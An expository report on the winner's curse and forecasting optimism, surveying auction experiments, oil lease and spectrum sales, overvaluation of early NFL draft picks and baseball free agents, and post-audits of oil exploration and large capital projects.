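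In a comment, Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999) showed that Kagel and Levin's 1986 revenue predictions were wrong. Kagel and Levin had assumed that the bidder with the lowest estimate would bid exactly that amount, but their rules did not require this. If everyone else followed the supposed equilibrium, that bidder could profit by bidding more. Kagel and Levin later reported that the correct equilibrium predicts an even larger rise in revenue, so the actual results fall further short of the theory than they first appeared to.

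Cox and his coauthors also ran statistical tests on the auctions without announcements and generally found no significant winner's curse, with limited evidence of one in the larger groups. This makes Kagel and Levin's explanation for the fall in revenue less certain. They suggest a cleaner test would be to announce an extra estimate drawn at random, so that no bidder's private information becomes public.

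English auctions gave similar results. *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions* (Levin, Kagel and Richard, 1996) compared revenue in English auctions with revenue in first-price auctions. The predicted changes in the table vary irregularly because they use the estimates that the experimenters actually drew.

| Bidders | ε | Predicted change in revenue | Actual change |
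|---|---|---|---|
| 4 novices | $6 | +$1.54 | −$1.54 |
| 4 novices | $12 | +$2.76 | −$0.54 |
| 4 novices | $24 | +$8.10 | +$1.09 |
| 7 novices | $6 | +$0.10 | −$1.98 |
| 7 novices | $12 | +$1.08 | −$1.95 |
| 4 very experienced | $18 | +$3.96 | +$2.21 |
| 4 very experienced | $30 | +$2.98 | +$1.20 |
| 7 very experienced | $18 | +$2.85 | −$0.25 |

Revenue mostly fell among novices because the English auction reduced their losses. In groups of seven with ε at $6, novices lost an average of $3.85 per auction in the first-price format and $1.87 in the English one. Among very experienced bidders, revenue rose by a statistically significant amount only in groups of four with ε at $18. Those groups had been earning about half of the equilibrium profit in first-price auctions. Very experienced bidders in groups of seven had earned only about a fifth of it, and the English auction brought no extra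 revenue from them.

The bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own estimate with those of everyone who had dropped out, although in theory they should have averaged it with only the lowest one. In the four-bidder example, this makes no difference to the price, because the average of $114, $126 and $138 is also $126. Levin and his coauthors point out that the bidders' rule is natural to use and doesn't require anyone to understand the adverse selection effect of winning. An English auction can therefore protect people from a mistake they still don't recognize. With other kinds of error, the two rules could lead to quite different bids, and bidders who kept averaging all the estimates might then lose money.

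Inferring an estimate from when a bidder drops out is also harder than reading it in an announcement. In later English auctions with six novices and ε at $12, bidders lost an average of $1.55 without an announcement but made $1.56 when the experimenters announced the lowest estimate before the bidding. The difference is only weakly significant.

Bidders don't always make enough use of information, even when it is announced plainly. In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro gave pairs of bidders some information that both could see and some that only one could see. The bidders reacted too little to both kinds and overbid by more than the standard winner's curse would explain.

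### Surveys, royalties and spectrum sales

A government that sells oil leases could conduct its own seismic survey and publish the results before the sale. In theory, this would reduce the profit companies earn from private surveys and might save them the cost of some of those surveys. The experiments suggest that the government would gain only if the companies already allowed for the adverse selection effect, as bidders on wildcat tracts mostly seem to have done. If the companies were overbidding, publishing the survey would protect them at the government's expense.

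When an item's value to bidders is partly private and partly common, better information also affects who wins. Suppose one collector's enjoyment of a painting is worth $20,000 more than a rival's, but the rival overestimates its resale price by $30,000. The rival may then outbid the collector who values the painting more. A credible appraisal of the resale price makes this less likely. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 1999) showed in a model of such sales that information from the auctioneer increases both efficiency and revenue. *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (2002) found that public information improved efficiency in laboratory auctions, but by less than predicted.

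A royalty links the payment to the outcome. The buyer pays a bid at the sale and later pays a fixed share of whatever the object yields. If the seller in the four-bidder example takes a sixth of the object's value, the companies bid for the remaining five sixths, so all their bids fall by a sixth. The winner bids $100 and later pays a royalty of $22. The seller receives $122 instead of $120, and the winner's profit falls from $12 to $10. The royalty also reduces an overbidder's loss by a sixth, because the bidder pays less when the object turns out to be worth less.

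By this logic the government would want a very high royalty, but a high royalty discourages the company from developing the tract. Suppose a field would yield $100 million of oil at a cost of $90 million. A royalty of one sixth of the revenue comes to about $17 million, which is more than the $10 million profit, so the company would leave the oil in the ground. Taking a share of the profit instead avoids this problem, but the government then has to check the company's costs.

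Companies still made a good deal of profit on the wildcat leases of 1954 to 1970 after paying the one-sixth royalty. Without comparable leases sold at a different royalty rate, it is harder to tell how much the royalty added to the government's revenue.

Sellers can also change the auction format. *An Empirical Perspective on Auctions* (Hendricks and Porter, 2006) describes a 2005 study by Shneyerov of municipal bonds sold in first-price auctions. Shneyerov rejected the hypothesis that values were private, then calculated each bidder's implied value, as economists had done for oil leases. This value is what the bidder would bid in a second-price auction if everyone bid rationally. Shneyerov estimated that second-price auctions would have raised about 20% more revenue. That effect is much larger than in most of the experiments, but the estimate assumes that bidders would adjust to the new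 format as the theory predicts.

*Spectrum* auctions, which sell the right to use certain radio frequencies, are the best-known auctions that use these ideas. In the format the US Federal Communications Commission adopted in 1994, many licenses are on sale at once, and bidders see the highest bids after each round before deciding whether to raise them. According to Kagel and Levin, the designers of the recent spectrum auctions chose ascending prices both to limit the winner's curse and to raise revenue from bidders who avoid it. Experimenters also tested the complicated bidding software in the laboratory.

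The US government sold more than 10,000 licenses for a total of $23.9 billion between July 1994 and July 2000. In April 2000, a British auction of mobile phone licenses raised £22.5 billion, and some critics suspected a winner's curse because the bids were so large. The format can clearly handle very large sales, but we can't tell from these totals what sealed bids would have raised or whether the winners overpaid.

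### Several units, unequal bidders and collusion

Milgrom and Weber's proof covers the sale of a single object, whereas a spectrum auction sells many related licenses. *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Perry and Reny, 1997) gives a counterexample to the principle with only two bidders and two units, sold in an extended version of the second-price auction. In such an auction, unlike in the sale of one object, a bidder can win one unit while its losing bid for the other sets the price its rival pays.

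*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 1998) explains that large bidders can also lower the price by asking for less. Suppose two identical licenses are on sale at a single rising price. A large company values each at $10 million, and a small one wants only one license, which it values at $8 million. If the large company bids for both, the price rises to $8 million before the small one quits, and the large company makes $4 million. If it bids for only one, the auction ends at once with a price near zero, and it makes almost $10 million. The seller then receives almost nothing, and one license goes to the company that values it less.

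Milgrom and Weber also assume that the bidders are alike apart from their estimates. In theory, a slight advantage can have a large effect in an English auction with two bidders. If one of them values the object a little more, the other can expect to win only when the object is a bad buy, and so bids cautiously. The favored bidder then has less to fear from winning and bids more boldly, which makes the other even more cautious. As a result, the favored bidder always wins, at a low price. In a laboratory experiment by Rose and Kagel, however, bidders with a small advantage won 27% of the auctions, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and revenue did not change significantly.

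A better-informed bidder can help the seller. Among very experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's 1999 experiment, one rival who knew the object's exact value raised average revenue by $1.76 in groups of four and $0.74 in groups of seven when ε was $18. The informed bidder bids fairly close to the true value, so rivals can rarely win at a very low price. In older models, the uninformed bidders have no private information and would make no profit even without an informed rival, so adding an informed bidder can only reduce the seller's revenue.

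Real sales show how much differences between bidders can matter. Hendricks and Porter report that Athey, Levin and Seira compared open and sealed auctions of US timber, where the bidders are sawmills and smaller logging companies. Mills tend to value timber more, which gives them an advantage in an open auction. In a sealed auction, they bid further below their valuations than loggers do, so loggers have a better chance of winning and are more likely to take part. After allowing for differences between the tracts, the economists found that sealed auctions brought significantly higher winning bids in Montana and Idaho, and similar ones in California. Under Milgrom and Weber's ranking, the open auctions should have brought higher prices. The ranking can also fail when bidders dislike risk, because they may then bid more in a first-price auction to reduce the chance of losing.

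Collusion may have contributed to the difference in Montana and Idaho. Open bidding helps honest bidders judge the object's value, but it also helps a cartel enforce its agreements. Suppose several mills agree to let one of them win a tract cheaply. In a sealed auction, another member can cheat by secretly bidding slightly more than the agreed amount, and the others find out too late to respond. In an open auction, the others see the higher bid and can immediately outbid it, so the member gains nothing by cheating.

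Athey, Levin and Seira used the sealed bids to predict what the open auctions would have raised with and without collusion among the mills. In Montana and Idaho, the actual prices fell between the two predictions. In California, they were close to the prediction without collusion.

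## Overpayment for early draft picks and free agents in sport

Professional sports teams, like oil companies bidding for leases, pay for things of uncertain value. Everyone can see within a few seasons how good a player is, whereas oil companies wait years to learn what a lease was worth, and outsiders never see the estimates behind their bids.

The National Football League (NFL), the main American football league, assigns new players to teams through an annual *draft*. The teams take turns picking players, nearly all from universities, over seven rounds. In each round, the team with the worst record in the previous season picks first and the champion picks last. Players can sign only with the team that picked them.

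The draft suits a study of overestimation because all the teams judge the same players, trade picks with each other, and can later observe even the players they passed over. The league also caps what each team may spend on pay, and most teams spend at or near the cap, so overpaying for one player leaves even a rich owner with less to spend on the others. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2012) used draft records to test whether teams pay too much for early picks.

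### The price of an early pick

A team might give up the 4th pick and receive the 12th and 31st in return. Massey and Thaler collected 1,078 trades from 1983 to 2008 and set aside those that also involved established players, whose value would have been another unknown. They assumed that both sides of a trade were worth the same and that a pick's value, relative to the first pick, follows the curve

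v(t) = exp(−λ(t − 1)^β)

Here t is the pick's place in the draft, and λ and β determine how fast the value falls. Each trade gives one equation, and the values that best fit 313 trades of same-year picks are λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698. On this curve, the 4th pick is worth 73% of the first, while the 12th and 31st together are worth 67%, so the team that moves up in the example gets slightly more than it gives up.

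| Pick | Price relative to the first pick, 1983–2008 | 1983–1992 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 68% | 62% | 75% |
| 10th | 51% | 44% | 59% |
| 16th | 38% | 32% | 46% |
| 32nd | 20% | 16% | 25% |
| 64th | 7% | 6% | 9% |

The curve fits the trades very closely, partly because teams came to use the same table of draft-pick values, known as "The Chart". Mike McCoy, an engineer and part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew it up in 1991 from trades made between 1987 and 1990. He meant only to describe how teams had been valuing picks, but the table spread as Cowboys staff moved to other teams, and it became the usual basis for negotiation.

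Teams also followed a rule for trading picks across years, under which a third-round pick this year buys a second-round pick next year. In an earlier draft of the paper, Massey and Thaler found that 26 of 35 one-for-one trades fit this rule exactly. The rule implies a discount rate of 136% a year, so teams valued next year's pick at less than half as much as the same pick this year.

### What the picks were worth

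What a team gives up for a pick should reflect the pick's *surplus value*, the worth of the player's performance minus the player's pay. The team can spend that saving on other players.

To estimate the market value of performance, Massey and Thaler sorted each player's seasons into five categories, from "not in the league" to selection for the Pro Bowl, the all-star game. They then estimated how pay depended on the previous five seasons for veterans in their sixth to eighth years who had signed at least one contract on the open market. On average, teams paid $0.9 million a year for a backup who started no games, $1.9 million for an occasional starter, $4.8 million for a regular starter and $8.2 million for a Pro Bowl player, in 2008 dollars. Massey and Thaler applied these values, adjusted for playing position, to the 1994 to 2008 seasons of all drafted players in their first five years,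 including those who had dropped out of the league.

Suppose a top pick earns $6 million a year and becomes a regular starter. His surplus, the value of his performance minus his salary, is −$1.2 million a year. A second-round pick who earns $1 million a year and starts only occasionally has a surplus of $0.9 million.

In the actual drafts, earlier picks performed better, but pay fell faster than performance as the draft went on. Surplus therefore rose through the first round, peaked near the start of the second, and then declined. It averaged $1.02 million per season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players. The medians were further apart, at $0.46 million and $0.76 million.

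The league gives its worst team the first pick to help it catch up. Massey and Thaler call the result the *loser's curse*, because the first pick produced less surplus than any other first-round pick. The name is a little misleading, since average surplus was positive throughout the draft and the worst team still gained by using its pick. It would have gained more by trading the pick for several later ones. Better-run teams can't correct the overvaluation, because they rarely hold the first pick and can't bet against it.

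These results depend on the dollar values, so Massey and Thaler also ran a test without them. For each first-round pick from 1991 to 2004, they listed the pairs of later picks that a team could have got for it at Chart prices, which gave 8,526 possible trades. On average, the two later players together started 5.4 more games per season than the first-round pick. For most picks, the trade made no statistically significant difference to the number of Pro Bowl selections.

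Two players will start more games than one, so a stricter comparison counts only the better of the two. That player still started 0.83 more games per season than the original pick, with no loss of Pro Bowl selections. This assumes the team can tell which player is better after seeing both, but that player would also have cost almost 50% less than the original pick.

### Which mistake the teams are making

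Massey and Thaler expected teams to overpay because several known biases would all push them in that direction.

Teams may not move their forecasts of players' performance far enough towards the average. A player who looks exceptional has probably been lucky as well as good, so the best forecast is less extreme than the scouting report. In their first five years, first-round NFL draft picks had more seasons without a start (15.3%) than Pro Bowl seasons (12.8%).

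An overconfident team overestimates its scouts' accuracy, so it may allow for too little error even if it knows it should allow for some. Experts tend to become more confident as they gather information, and teams gather the most about likely top picks. Yet a player turned out better than the next one picked at the same position only 52% of the time. Paine, in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, finds that the order of picks predicts careers fairly well on average, but that teams that beat those averages tend not to do so again. If some teams were much better judges of players than others, they should beat the averages repeatedly.

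When several teams want to move up in the draft for the same player, their competition can add a winner's curse. Massey and Thaler also cite Harrison and March for what this report calls the optimizer's curse, which can affect a team even when it has no rivals for the player.

*False consensus* is the tendency to assume that other people share one's opinions. A team that rates a player highly may think its rivals do too, and trade up to draft him when it could have waited.

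Researchers cannot separate these causes using trade data alone, because each leads teams to give up too much for early picks. Too little regression to the mean and overconfidence also produce the same extreme forecasts, so telling them apart requires knowing how much error the teams thought their forecasts contained. To isolate the winner's curse, researchers would want to know whether disappointment grows with the number of teams pursuing a player, but the trade records cover only completed deals.

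Massey and Thaler mention an unpublished analysis in which scouts predicted exceptional careers more often than players had them. Even ratings that are correct on average for players of each ability level would produce this result. Suppose players' abilities and scouts' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only 2.3% of players are at least two standard deviations above average in ability, but 7.9% receive a rating that high. The mistake is using the ratings as forecasts without shrinking them toward the average.

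The 221 players that teams traded up to get did no better, as a group, than other players picked at the same point. This counts against the defense that teams trade up when they know something special. It also suggests that false consensus is not the whole explanation. If a team was right about a player and wrong only in thinking its rivals agreed, then its rivals had underrated him, and he should have done better than others picked at that point.

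The Chart makes it harder still to infer teams' beliefs from their trades. A team that traded at the Chart's values in 2005 may have had no view of its own about the curve and adopted the judgments behind trades from the late 1980s. Massey and Thaler argue that the Chart turned early overconfidence into a norm, which executives hesitate to break because fans and the press may criticize them for trading a top pick for less than its Chart value.

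### Stars and salary rules

Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, object that teams may not want to maximize average surplus. A team that hopes to win a championship may care more about its chance of finding one transformational player, so giving up a lot for early picks could be rational. Suppose the first pick has a 10% chance of yielding such a player and two later picks have a 4% chance each. The two later picks have only a 7.8% chance of yielding at least one, even if the players chosen with them would start far more games.

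Massey and Thaler had tested a simpler version of this objection. They raised the value of the seven or so players each season who made all three official all-star teams, first by 50% and then by 100%, and surplus still rose through the first round. When they raised every player's value by 50%, surplus fell by about 20% over the round, while the price of picks fell by about 75%.

These tests don't fully answer Brill and Wyner, because they still add up value across players, as if two good players could replace a great one. Pro Bowl selection is also too broad a category to identify players who can transform a team. But Brill and Wyner's objection still requires evidence that elite players improve a team's chances by as much as the prices imply. Otherwise, one could make almost any steep price curve look rational by adjusting the definition of "elite". Massey and Thaler doubt that one player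 can matter so much in a sport with 22 regular starters on each team.

They also found that teams that gained surplus through trades went on to win more games. From 1997 to 2008, a team one standard deviation better at trading over four years won about a quarter of a game more per 16-game season. In the last four of those years, the difference was 1.5 games. Such teams may also have been better managed in other ways, so trading may not explain the whole difference.

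Salary rules strongly affect which picks yield the most surplus. If every new player earned the same, the first pick would yield the most, because performance is highest there. In the years Massey and Thaler studied, the league let teams with early picks spend more on new players, and most of that money went to the top picks. A 2011 labor agreement cut those players' pay. Massey and Thaler judged the change too small to alter their results, since it mainly affected the first three to five picks.

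Brill and Wyner repeated the calculation for the 2013 to 2023 drafts and found that surplus peaked around the middle of the first round. The loser's curse therefore persisted under the new pay rules, though with an earlier peak. The trade value of picks had changed little. If trade value followed surplus, cheaper contracts for the top players should have raised the value of the top picks relative to the rest. The lack of a clear response is consistent with teams valuing picks by convention, but also with teams caring about stars and not much about what they cost.

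Teams had adjusted somewhat before then. The trade value of the 10th pick rose from 44% of the first pick's in 1983–1992 to 59% in 2001–2008, which Massey and Thaler interpreted as slow and insufficient learning. Analysts have since published many alternative charts of pick values, but a Dartmouth article on draft trades quotes Bill Belichick, the longtime New England coach, as saying that everybody probably uses about the same one.

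A newer study by Shaffer and other researchers uses performance grades instead of salaries. According to Spill's *How NFL Draft Position Overpromises Player Potential*, the researchers used season grades from Pro Football Focus, a company that rates players, for 2,544 players picked from 2011 to 2020. The Brighter Side of News' *NFL teams may be overpaying to move up in the draft* reports that players from the last third of the first round did no better than those from the first third of the second. Massey and Thaler's price curve values the 27th pick, the middle of the first group, about 50% higher than the 38th, the middle of the second. A few extraordinary players may not stand out in average grades, though, so this evidence doesn't settle the argument about stars.

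Using veterans' pay to value performance is questionable if teams overpay veterans too. In that case, Massey and Thaler valued good performance too highly, which made early picks look better than they were, and correcting this would strengthen their result. Economists have mostly used baseball to study whether teams overpay on the open market.

### Free agents in baseball

Since 1976, baseball players with enough seniority have been able to become *free agents* and sell their services to the highest bidder. In 1980, Cassing and Douglas compared the salaries in 44 of the first such contracts with the extra revenue each player brought in. They concluded that teams had overpaid by 20% and lost money on 28 of the 44. Textbooks have often cited baseball as an example of the winner's curse, and Thaler included the study in the 1988 survey.

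Burger and Walters (2006), in *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse*, revalued the same 44 contracts and came to the opposite conclusion. Cassing and Douglas had relied on narrow statistics, such as slugging average, which measures only hitting. They valued Pete Rose, who signed with Philadelphia for $806,250 a year, at $411,698. Burger and Walters used a measure that also covers fielding and running to estimate how many extra games a team won because of each player, then multiplied this by the revenue from an extra win in that team's city. They estimated that Rose added 5.5 wins a year, worth $1.11 million in Philadelphia.

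| Contracts | Number that paid off | Overall return |
|---|---|---|
| 44 from the late 1970s, by Cassing and Douglas | 16 | −20% |
| The same 44, by Burger and Walters | 34 | over 70% |
| 203 from the late 1990s, by Burger and Walters | 95 | 3% |

The newer method is more convincing because it covers more of what players do and follows them through the whole contract. But such a large reversal shows that a player's value is hard to measure even with public statistics. Other tests also disagree with each other. Zimbalist estimated in 1992 that free agents in the late 1980s earned as much as 40% more than they brought in, while three other studies found their pay roughly in line with their value.

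In an unpublished 1996 paper, Blecherman and Camerer examined 32 free agents from 1990 and concluded that the winner's curse had continued. Burger and Walters reject their estimates, which imply that an extra win brings in more money for a small-city team than for a large-city one. Blecherman and Camerer also suggested that the curse might help explain why baseball's owners colluded to hold down salaries in the 1980s. In experiments, pooling information and limiting the number of bidders reduce overbidding, but owners can profit from collusion even without a winner's curse.

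By the late 1990s, free agents as a group earned about what they were worth. But teams in smaller cities profited on only 37 of 101 contracts and had an overall return of about −29%, while teams in larger cities profited on 58 of 102. Burger and Walters think teams in smaller cities didn't lower their bids enough to account for their smaller markets.

Selection may have added to these losses. An extra win was worth $2.53 million in New York and $1.01 million in a mid-sized market. If New York expected two extra wins from a player and bid their full value of $5.06 million, a team in a mid-sized market bidding the same way would have to expect more than five to outbid it. New York can't hire everyone, but a team from a smaller market that outbids richer rivals is especially likely to have overestimated the player.

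Burger and Walters also found that late-1970s teams paid more for players whose past performance had been erratic, even though the extra uncertainty should have made them more cautious. The pattern was no longer statistically significant in the late 1990s. Players who changed teams in those years gave a worse return than those who stayed. Their old teams may have known something about them that the new teams failed to allow for, or the players who stayed may have accepted less money to remain somewhere familiar.

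Baseball teams fare better when they don't have to bid against each other, as in the draft of amateur players. *Initial Public Offerings of Ballplayers* puts the expected return on the median first-round pick at 33% a year, even though most of these players never earn back their signing bonuses. Returns were lower for players straight from high school (27%) than for those from college (43%). According to the study, returns might be negative if teams had to compete for the same players.

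## Post-audits of oil exploration and capital projects

A *post-audit*, which oil companies usually call a *lookback*, compares a project's outcome with the forecast managers used to approve it. Economists who study lease sales and player drafts have to infer buyers' expectations from the prices they paid. A company that audits its own projects already has the forecasts, so it can estimate expected disappointment by averaging the shortfall over many projects.

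### How to make a post-audit

1. Keep the forecast as it stood at approval. Later versions take in news about the outcome and so make the forecasters look better than they were.
2. Wait for the outcome. An exploration well gives a usable answer within months, a new oil field only after several years of production.
3. Adjust for changes in prices and in the scope of the project.
4. Compare forecasts with outcomes over as many projects as possible, because one bad result may be bad luck.

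The price adjustment matters a good deal in oil. Suppose a company expects to produce 2 million barrels from a field and sell them at $50 each, for $100 million. The field produces only 1.6 million barrels, but the price rises to $75, so the revenue is $120 million. The company earns more than it expected even though its engineers overestimated production by a quarter. At the forecast price, the revenue would have been $80 million.

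Audits of production avoid this problem by counting barrels. The Norwegian government requires oil companies to report production forecasts for their fields, and *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts made at approval with actual production. It scored only the first four years because companies often drill extra wells later that were not in the original plan, and the forecast then no longer describes the same project. Projects started 202 days late on average, so the researchers shifted each forecast to start in the year production began, which let them judge the production forecasts separately from the schedules.

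That last choice makes the forecasts look better. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, did the calculation both ways for a larger set of 71 Norwegian fields, discounting later production by 8.5% a year. Over four years the fields delivered 76% of the expected value with delays removed and 69% with delays included. Engineers need the first figure to check a reservoir model, but the second reflects what investors received.

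### Scoring a range

Each Norwegian forecast includes a low, an expected and a high figure. Production should have a 10% chance of falling below the low figure and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one. Suppose a company expects 10 million barrels, with a low figure of 7 million and a high figure of 13 million. If the field produces 8 million, the company was too optimistic, but the outcome is still within its range. If the field produces 6 million, the outcome is outside the range as well. A single miss doesn't show that a company's ranges are too narrow, but over many fields about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them.

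Bratvold and his coauthors could score 32 fields in this way:

| Production in the first four years | Share if the ranges were accurate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 59% (19 fields) |
| Inside the range | 80% | 31% (10 fields) |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 9% (3 fields) |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers had to build each four-year range from yearly ones, which they did by adding the yearly variances. This is correct only if forecast errors in different years are uncorrelated, but a field that produces less than forecast one year usually does so again the next. In the extreme case, where the same error persists for four equal years, the correct range would be twice as wide. Nesvold and Bratvold instead used the companies' own forecasts of cumulative production. After four years, the share of fields below the low figure was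 closer to 40%. That is still about four times what it should be, and with delays included, only half of the outcomes fell inside the range.

A range can miss because its center is too high or because it is too narrow. To separate the two, Nesvold and Bratvold moved all the forecasts down by the average shortfall. Fewer outcomes then fell below the ranges, but the number above them rose by about as much, so the share inside hardly changed. The companies had been both too optimistic and overconfident. This is less certain for the older forecasts, because the government's early guidelines did not specify which probabilities the low and high figures should represent.

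### Exploration wells

Before drilling, a company estimates the chance of finding oil or gas and how much there will be if it does. Companies tend to underestimate how often they will find something and overestimate the size of what they find.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* cover the size of finds over several decades:

| Forecasts | Average overestimate of size |
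|---|---|
| License applications, 8th to 14th rounds | 2.2 times |
| Wildcat wells drilled 1990–1997 | 2.5 times |
| Wildcat wells drilled 1998–2007 | 2.5 times |
| Oil finds, 2007–2016 | 1.4 times |
| Gas finds, 2007–2016 | 2.1 times |

Companies may exaggerate in a license application for strategic reasons, so the directorate also collected the estimates that companies made just before drilling, but these were no better. For oil, 58% of the finds in 2007–2016 fell inside the stated range, compared with two in ten in the license applications. But the directorate had switched from counting wells to counting drilling targets, of which a well may have several, and it warns against a direct comparison. It also left out "surprise finds" that had no forecast. These are about as large an underestimate as a company can make, so leaving them out makes the industry look more optimistic than it was.

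To judge a whole drilling program, auditors combine the two forecasts. A prospect with a 30% chance of holding 100 million barrels counts as 30 million. Milkov (2022), in *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022*, set recent Mexican wells beside two earlier audits:

| Wells | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Volume found, as a share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
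| Norway, 1990–2002 (300 wells) | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 (126 wells) | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 (80 wells) | 35% | 58% | 89% |

The Mexican total, which covers the 71 wells with reported volumes, depends heavily on luck and timing. After 53 wells, the companies had found only about half of what they had predicted. Then Pemex, the state oil company, made four discoveries far larger than expected. Over the whole period, Pemex found 2.4 times its predicted volume, while the international companies found a third of theirs. Most individual forecasts were poor, and 21 of the 37 discoveries were either more than twice or less than half the predicted size. When a few big finds dominate the total, even an audit of 70 wells can make the forecasts look good or bad depending on when it ends.

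Two errors that offset each other can also produce an accurate total. Harper (1999), in *Deepwater Exploration*, reports that BP found 80% of what it had predicted from more than 100 deepwater wells over 15 years. The total came much closer to the prediction after 1993, but mainly because BP made more discoveries than it had predicted. Its estimates of their size remained poor.

The forecasts of success look low partly because of how success is defined. A well that finds some oil, but too little to be worth producing, counts as a geological success. Harper (2000), in *15 Years of Prospect Risk Assessment in BP*, found that BP's pessimism shrank considerably once such finds were excluded. Investors need to know the chance of a profitable find, and *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?* (2018) concludes that this chance is generally much lower than companies predict, because the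 volumes found are smaller than predicted.

Not every company overestimates. Rudolph and Goulding's *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results* (2017) judged ExxonMobil's forecasts of both risk and volume from 1994 to 2015 to be "objective" over all its wells, though very uncertain for any one of them. Citron's *Performance Tracking* (2020) mentions a large American company that underestimated its finds from 2012 to 2016 because of one reservoir in one area. However, companies decide for themselves whether to publish such results, and Milkov observes that their own recent reports are much more favorable than independent audits. The consultants Bond, Citron and Weaver, who also had access to unpublished data, compiled 14 studies from around the world in *Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (2022) and found a pervasive tendency for discoveries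 to fall in the lowest fifth of the forecast range.

### Oil fields and other large projects

A company that decides to develop a field has already drilled it and knows much more about it than about an untested prospect, but production forecasts are still too high. Nandurdikar and Wallace examined nearly 150 projects for *Failure to Produce* (2011), using the records of the consultancy Independent Project Analysis. Accounts of the projects' average production differ slightly. *Production Forecasting Optimism* puts it at 75% of the forecast, and at 55% for projects with known underground problems. JPT's *Taking a Closer Look at Why Projects Fail* puts it at 81% and adds that three projects in four produced less than planned. The Norwegian fields are similar, with production averaging 75% to 85% of the forecast in the second to fifth years.

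After ten years, the average Norwegian field had caught up with its production forecast. Nesvold and Bratvold attribute little of this to good forecasting, since fields that old have usually received large additional investments. Oil produced later than planned is also worth less. Bratvold and his coauthors cite an earlier estimate that overspending, delays and low production reduced the value of Norwegian developments from 1995 to 2017 by 474 billion kroner, or about $57 billion.

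Companies' estimates of a field's ultimate yield also shrink. *BAD NEWS* (Carstens, 2021) describes a consultant's check of some 40 Norwegian fields that had started production since 2010. The reserves stated at approval were on average almost 20% higher than those stated after production began. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with actual production, because both figures are estimates.

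Outside the oil industry, Statman and Tyebjee reviewed the evidence on companies' investment forecasts in *Optimistic Capital Budgeting Forecasts* (1985) and found that it pointed mostly towards optimism. The best-known later data come from a 2002 study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, which compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. After adjusting for inflation, final costs exceeded the estimates by 28% on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

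Their 2005 study of demand had more mixed results, with forecasts that were too optimistic for rail but not for roads. On average, new railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast, while new roads carried nearly 10% more traffic. The road forecasts were still inaccurate, as half of them were wrong by more than 20% in one direction or the other.

By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the collection had grown to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Meeting all three targets is a demanding standard, since only 12.5% of projects would do so if each had an independent 50% chance of meeting each target. That is still 25 times the share Flyvbjerg found.

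### What the records leave out

A post-audit covers only the projects a company approved. A football team can watch how the players it passed over perform, but if managers reject a good project, nobody finds out what it would have earned. A post-audit can therefore measure disappointment but usually not regret.

This also limits what a company can learn from its successes. Peel and Brooks (2016), in *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics*, warn against applying past success rates to new prospects if earlier drilling took the "cream" of the opportunities. Suppose a company has 100 prospects, drills the 20 best and finds oil in ten. The 50% success rate is a poor guide to the other 80, which the company left undrilled because they looked worse.

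Some approved projects are missing from the records too. Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields between 1995 and 2017, but Bratvold and his coauthors had usable oil forecasts and production data for only 56, and could assess the forecast ranges for only 32. Some companies had given no range, or had set the low and high figures equal to the expected one. These companies were probably not the most careful forecasters. If a company abandons a project halfway, there is no production to compare with the forecast. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors suspected that their sample made planners look better than they were, because well-run projects keep better records.

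The delay is the hardest problem to fix. An audit that needs four years of production, after nearly three years of construction, evaluates decisions made nearly seven years earlier. By then the people responsible have often moved on, as Capen complained about lease sales. Those who remain may blame a shortfall on a delayed rig or an unexpected fault in the rock, and they may be right about that project. But bad luck can't explain shortfalls in most of the projects, since good luck should be about as common. It is disputed whether the remaining cause is biased forecasting or the selection of overestimated projects, and an average shortfall is consistent with either.

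### Whether companies that audit forecast better

The most encouraging case is Amoco, an American oil company that later merged with BP. In the early 1990s it began to compare its forecasts with drilling results every year. Bond and his coauthors report that in each of the first three years, Amoco found less than the amount it had forecast an 80% chance of reaching. It then offered its technical staff a reward if the year's total landed near the middle of the forecast range, and for the next three years the totals were within the limits management set. In the seventh year the company badly underestimated its finds. It traced the error to two wells where it had made the same mistake in converting seismic readings into depths. Amoco corrected the method throughout the company, and the following year's forecast was acceptable again.

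The company's audit led directly to a fix, which is about as strong as such evidence gets. But the evidence comes from one company, and Bond and his coauthors work for a firm that advises oil companies on these reviews.

*Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP* (McMaster and Carragher, 2003) credits the two companies' new methods of assessing risk with raising the share of commercially successful wells from less than 20% to more than 60%. Over the same period, however, the companies cut high-risk wells from more than 60% of their drilling to less than 10%. If high-risk wells succeeded 10% of the time and all others 35%, cutting the high-risk share from 60% to 10% would raise the overall success rate from 20% to about 33%, even if forecasts did not improve. Drilling fewer high-risk wells may have been wise, but it doesn't show that the companies judged risk more accurately. BP also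 improved without Amoco's formal scoring or its link to pay, so it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed.

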